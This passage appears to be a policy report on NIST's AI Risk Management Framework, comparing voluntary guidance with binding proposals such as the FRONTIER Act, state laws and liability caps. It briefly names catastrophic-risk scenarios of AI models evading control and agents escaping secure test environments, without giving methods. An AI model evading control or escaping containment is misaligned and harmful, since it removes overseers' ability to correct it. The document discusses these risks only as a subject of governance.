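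NIST's record on speed is mixed. It released the joint guidance on incidents in AI training within about three months of the July break-in, faster than most legislatures can pass a law. But the AI RMF itself has stayed at version 1.0 since January 2023. Kerry thought NIST might issue version 1.1 and later versions before the full formal review it expected to conduct by 2028.

NIST started its zero drafts because standards bodies can take a long time to reach consensus, while people who work with AI want standards urgently. But NIST does not expect to maintain the testing standard after submitting its draft, and will have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor. The agency would then lose the ability to update the text whenever the science changed, which defenders claim is the main advantage of this kind of guidance.

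### The AI Action Plan and the revision

The Trump administration, by contrast, wants less social content in the AI RMF. According to NIST, the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The administration is in effect treating the framework as too sociotechnical, or at least as sociotechnical in the wrong way.

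Deleting topics from the framework does not produce guidance on the ones that remain, although a related argument for narrowing it is reasonable. A company that has to consider sustainability, fairness and mass casualties under the same four functions may give each too little attention, and disputes over the first two could put off people who would readily agree about the third. The most obvious target in version 1.0 is Govern 3, which gives priority to diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce. Without it, the sentence about stopping would be just as vague, and organisations would still set their own risk tolerance. They might also lose a useful prompt to involve people who could notice harms that a more uniform team would miss.

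Misinformation is more closely linked to severe risk, and NIST's Generative AI Profile also covers it. NIST describes the instruction as applying to the AI RMF itself, and it is unclear whether the agency will change the profile too.

The same plan has also led to work on more dangerous failures. It prompted a May 2026 workshop on managing AI incidents, with more than 400 participants. According to NIST, the resulting report covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, as well as attacks on AI systems. So the administration's dislike of some of the AI RMF's language does not mean it is uninterested in severe risk.

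NIST has not yet released the revised framework. In August 2026, a notice on the online edition described a new version as "in progress" but gave no date and specified no changes other than the deletions. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which leads work on the AI RMF, updated its programme page on 30 September. The page lists five areas of work, including testing, standards and uses in manufacturing, but does not mention frontier models or catastrophic risk. The programme's new "super intelligence" label does not indicate a change in focus. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order behind the label leaves existing legal definitions unchanged.

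NIST has published nothing indicating that the revision will cover frontier risk, let alone define "catastrophic" or set a threshold. It may not plan to cover frontier risk, since CAISI already handles much of the agency's work on advanced models.

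## Whether voluntary guidance is enough

Developers would be free to ignore even very good guidance for frontier models. Critics who want binding standards think this matters more than anything in the framework's text.

### The argument for binding standards

Critics of relying on voluntary guidance first argue that if a frontier model helps someone spread a pathogen, most of the victims will never have used the model or had any say in its release. The developer collects the revenue but bears only a small part of the harm.

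Competition makes voluntary guidance less effective, because a developer that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that this pressure leads AI companies to advance capabilities at the expense of thorough safety work. The AI RMF does little to counter the pressure, since a company can choose a high risk tolerance when it has the most to gain from endangering other people's lives.

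The premise about competition is the least certain. A developer would lose customers and staff after a serious accident, and a bank or hospital may pay more for a model it trusts. But failures damage a developer's reputation mainly when customers see them often. A company could run a one-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe every year and look as careful as its rivals for a very long time. The argument also shows only that developers may accept too much risk, not that a government would choose a better limit.

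Companies can also deliver less than they voluntarily promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside safety researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

In the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), Mingyan Liu classifies the AI RMF as soft law, meaning guidance or commitments that no authority directly enforces but that can still shape conduct. Liu credits soft law with speed and with getting companies to help write rules instead of fighting them, but sees it as a stage on the way to legislation. If left in place indefinitely, Liu argues, it would produce "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

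### How guidance can gain legal force

Defenders reply that voluntary guidance can have legal consequences. Under US negligence law, a company that fails to take reasonable care may owe damages to the people it injures, and courts can look to published standards when deciding what was reasonable. Kierans and colleagues argue that this already gives the AI RMF potential legal weight.

In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat owner had breached the duty of care by not having a working radio receiver on board, even though going without one was common practice. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer could not excuse skipping a safety test just by showing that its rivals skipped it too. A victim's lawyer might also quote NIST's sentence about stopping when catastrophic risks are present. The developer would answer that it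 had followed the framework and stayed within its own risk tolerance, and the court would have to decide for itself whether that tolerance was reasonable.

Some state laws offer some legal protection to companies that follow NIST guidance. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave a company a defence if it found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with the AI RMF or a comparable framework. Legislators have since reopened the act, so the defence may not survive unchanged. Texas's 2025 AI law protects a company that discovers a violation through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile or a similar framework.

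These provisions give companies a reason to use NIST's work, but not much reason to test for catastrophic risk. Colorado's original act dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and the Texas law mostly bans specific intentional abuses. The NIST profile that the Texas law rewards companies for following also leaves out loss of control.

Liability is a weak deterrent when the harm exceeds what a company could pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion expects to earn $500 million from a release that has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice the gain, so the release is a bad bet for society. But the company cannot lose more than the $100 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Even if courts held it liable for all the damage, it would gain $400 million on average.

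Kierans and colleagues recognise this problem and turn to nuclear power, where an accident could also exceed the industry's ability to compensate victims. They call the AI RMF a strong foundation and propose that its next version:

- describe how to document active work on safety problems, beyond compliance
- give guidance on avoiding "strategic overlooking", the habit of ignoring uncomfortable knowledge that preceded the Fukushima disaster
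- define roles and processes that prevent over-reliance on automated decisions about risk
- provide detailed templates for governance practices that show an organisation is learning
- require transparent records of risk trade-offs and the reasons for them
- require organisations to include diverse expertise and the views of those affected

The records of trade-offs would probably help a court most, because they would show what a developer knew and why it went ahead. None of the six additions sets a limit on risk. The researchers suggest that a federal body could certify companies that follow these practices, and that certified companies could have their liability capped. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits liability for a US nuclear accident to the maximum insurance available. A cap would further reduce an AI developer's incentive to avoid disaster, so the certification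 would have to be demanding enough to compensate.

In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The bill could help victims who can trace their injury to a model, but it would not give the developer more money to pay them.

### What companies promise on their own

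The case for binding standards would be weaker if developers set themselves demanding rules. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. The paper supports each of its 780 scores with quotations and reasoning so that others can check them.

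Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that followed the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it set thresholds using words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. In their policies, many companies said they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

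The widest gap was in governance, where the median score was 20% but the best available practices would have earned 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. A vague threshold for loss of control may be excusable because the science is immature, but companies can appoint a risk officer or an auditor without new science.

This study measures company policies, not use of the AI RMF, so it cannot show whether NIST's framework works. It is relevant because the AI RMF also relies on companies to choose their own risk tolerance, and few of those studied had stated one clearly. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and a company may do more or less than its documents promise. Scoring involved subjective judgement, and assessors with other priorities might have scored the companies differently. All the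 researchers worked at SaferAI at the time, and one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped write the risk management framework behind the criteria. The companies may also have changed their policies since December 2025.

Enforcing such policies does not fully solve the problem. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. A promise to pause at a particular test score is much easier to break than a statement that the company "may consider" pausing. The fine could therefore encourage vaguer policies unless someone other than the developer sets minimum requirements.

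### Executive order, state laws and federal proposals

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on advanced AI, keeps federal testing voluntary. According to Liu, it asks developers to submit unreleased frontier models to the government up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, and it rules out mandatory licensing. The government's benchmarking is classified, so the public cannot see what a model had to pass. According to a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the order's "trusted partner" label has no established criteria, and NIST should publish some.

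California, New York and Illinois have gone beyond voluntary guidance by passing laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The version of New York's law that the governor announced in December 2025 requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, which could include the AI RMF.

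The most detailed proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a set of principles in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November, would sort models into hazard levels.

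| Measure | Who is covered | What it asks for | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Early government access to unreleased models | Federal government | None |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework and incident reports | State authorities | Up to $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for larger companies | Public reports, safety frameworks and audits | Private auditors, licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million a day for most violations and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
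| Cantwell's framework | Developers of AI that could cause catastrophic harm | Compliance with federal standards before release | Independent auditors and government experts | "Consequences", as a principle |
| November hazard-level proposal | Developers of the most advanced models | Safeguards matched to the hazard level | Federal examiners inside companies | Civil liability and penalties for hiding serious risks in defence AI |

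Unlike the AI RMF, the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk. Under the Act, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

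Under the bill, a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would write a safety framework with its own risk thresholds. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed it. For companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, a government-licensed verifier would also judge, at least every six months, whether the safeguards were adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer would no longer make that judgement, but a verifier who expected a model to speed up cancer research could still approve a lot of risk.

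The bill also contains something close to an enforceable version of NIST's sentence about stopping. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Because an order could cover internal use, the government could act before a model was released, which matters after the July 2026 break-in.

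The government could raise the bill's computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. This suits a fast-moving field badly, because the government could not extend the law to the smaller but equally capable models that worry defenders of flexible guidance.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law, and it will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it is enacted first. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent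 Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). That would apply something like the negligence standard before any harm occurred.

### What NIST and CAISI would do

The FRONTIER Act does not mention NIST, CAISI or the AI RMF. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the regulations and license the verifiers. Developers would have to explain how they use "widely-accepted national, international, and industry" practices, so the AI RMF might still have some influence.

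Cantwell would greatly expand the role of NIST, which has no regulatory power. Its experts would write measurable, enforceable standards for catastrophic risks, including loss of human control and agents escaping secure test environments. Developers could not release covered models until an independent audit confirmed that the models met the standards.

The November proposal divides the work among NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies. Within six months, they would publish hazard levels and matching safeguards, modelled on the government's existing classifications for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. That is fast compared with the AI RMF, which took NIST about 18 months from its first request for information to version 1.0.

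Any larger role for CAISI would also depend on its independence. Officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A centre that answers to the White House could struggle to declare a favoured company's model unsafe, or face pressure to find fault with a disfavoured one.

### Cost, conflicting rules and immature science

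Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that separate state rules are costly and confusing. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Londono argues that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono adds that the administration prefers light regulation and might veto a bill, but sees an opening for a modest law.

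Cost is a weaker objection to rules for frontier developers than to rules for everyone who uses AI. The FRONTIER Act's framework and audit duties would apply only to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and they could afford an auditor. Conflicting state rules are a more reasonable worry. The three existing frontier laws share the same main elements, so companies could often prepare one safety framework for all three, but they would still face different deadlines, definitions and enforcers.

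Preempting state law is risky if the federal replacement is not ready. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another federal proposal, warns of a gap between the end of state law and the start of a working federal system. The FRONTIER Act appears to have this problem. It does not delay its ban on state rules, but it would give large developers at least a year to publish their frameworks. The first verifier assessments could come even later, because the government would first have to write regulations and license the verifiers. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill sets no end date. Congress could reduce the risk by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

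The best argument against binding standards is that the science of evaluating AI is immature. The same critique points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or self-improving AI, or even for measuring whether a model could help with a cyberattack or biological weapon. Under the proposal it examines, CAISI would develop these methods later with the companies whose models it would measure. A bad test could be worse than none if companies could use a passing result as a legal excuse. In the American Enterprise Institute's report, John Bailey prefers to start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

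But many binding duties do not depend on solving these measurement problems. A law can require a company to report a stolen model, give auditors access to its records or name an executive responsible for safety, even if no one can quantify the risk of losing control. Deciding when to halt a model is harder. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to apply any relevant methods the department had published, but could still issue an order if there were none. The developer could then challenge the final order in court as arbitrary, and judges would have to review a decision about catastrophic risk without an agreed way to measure it.
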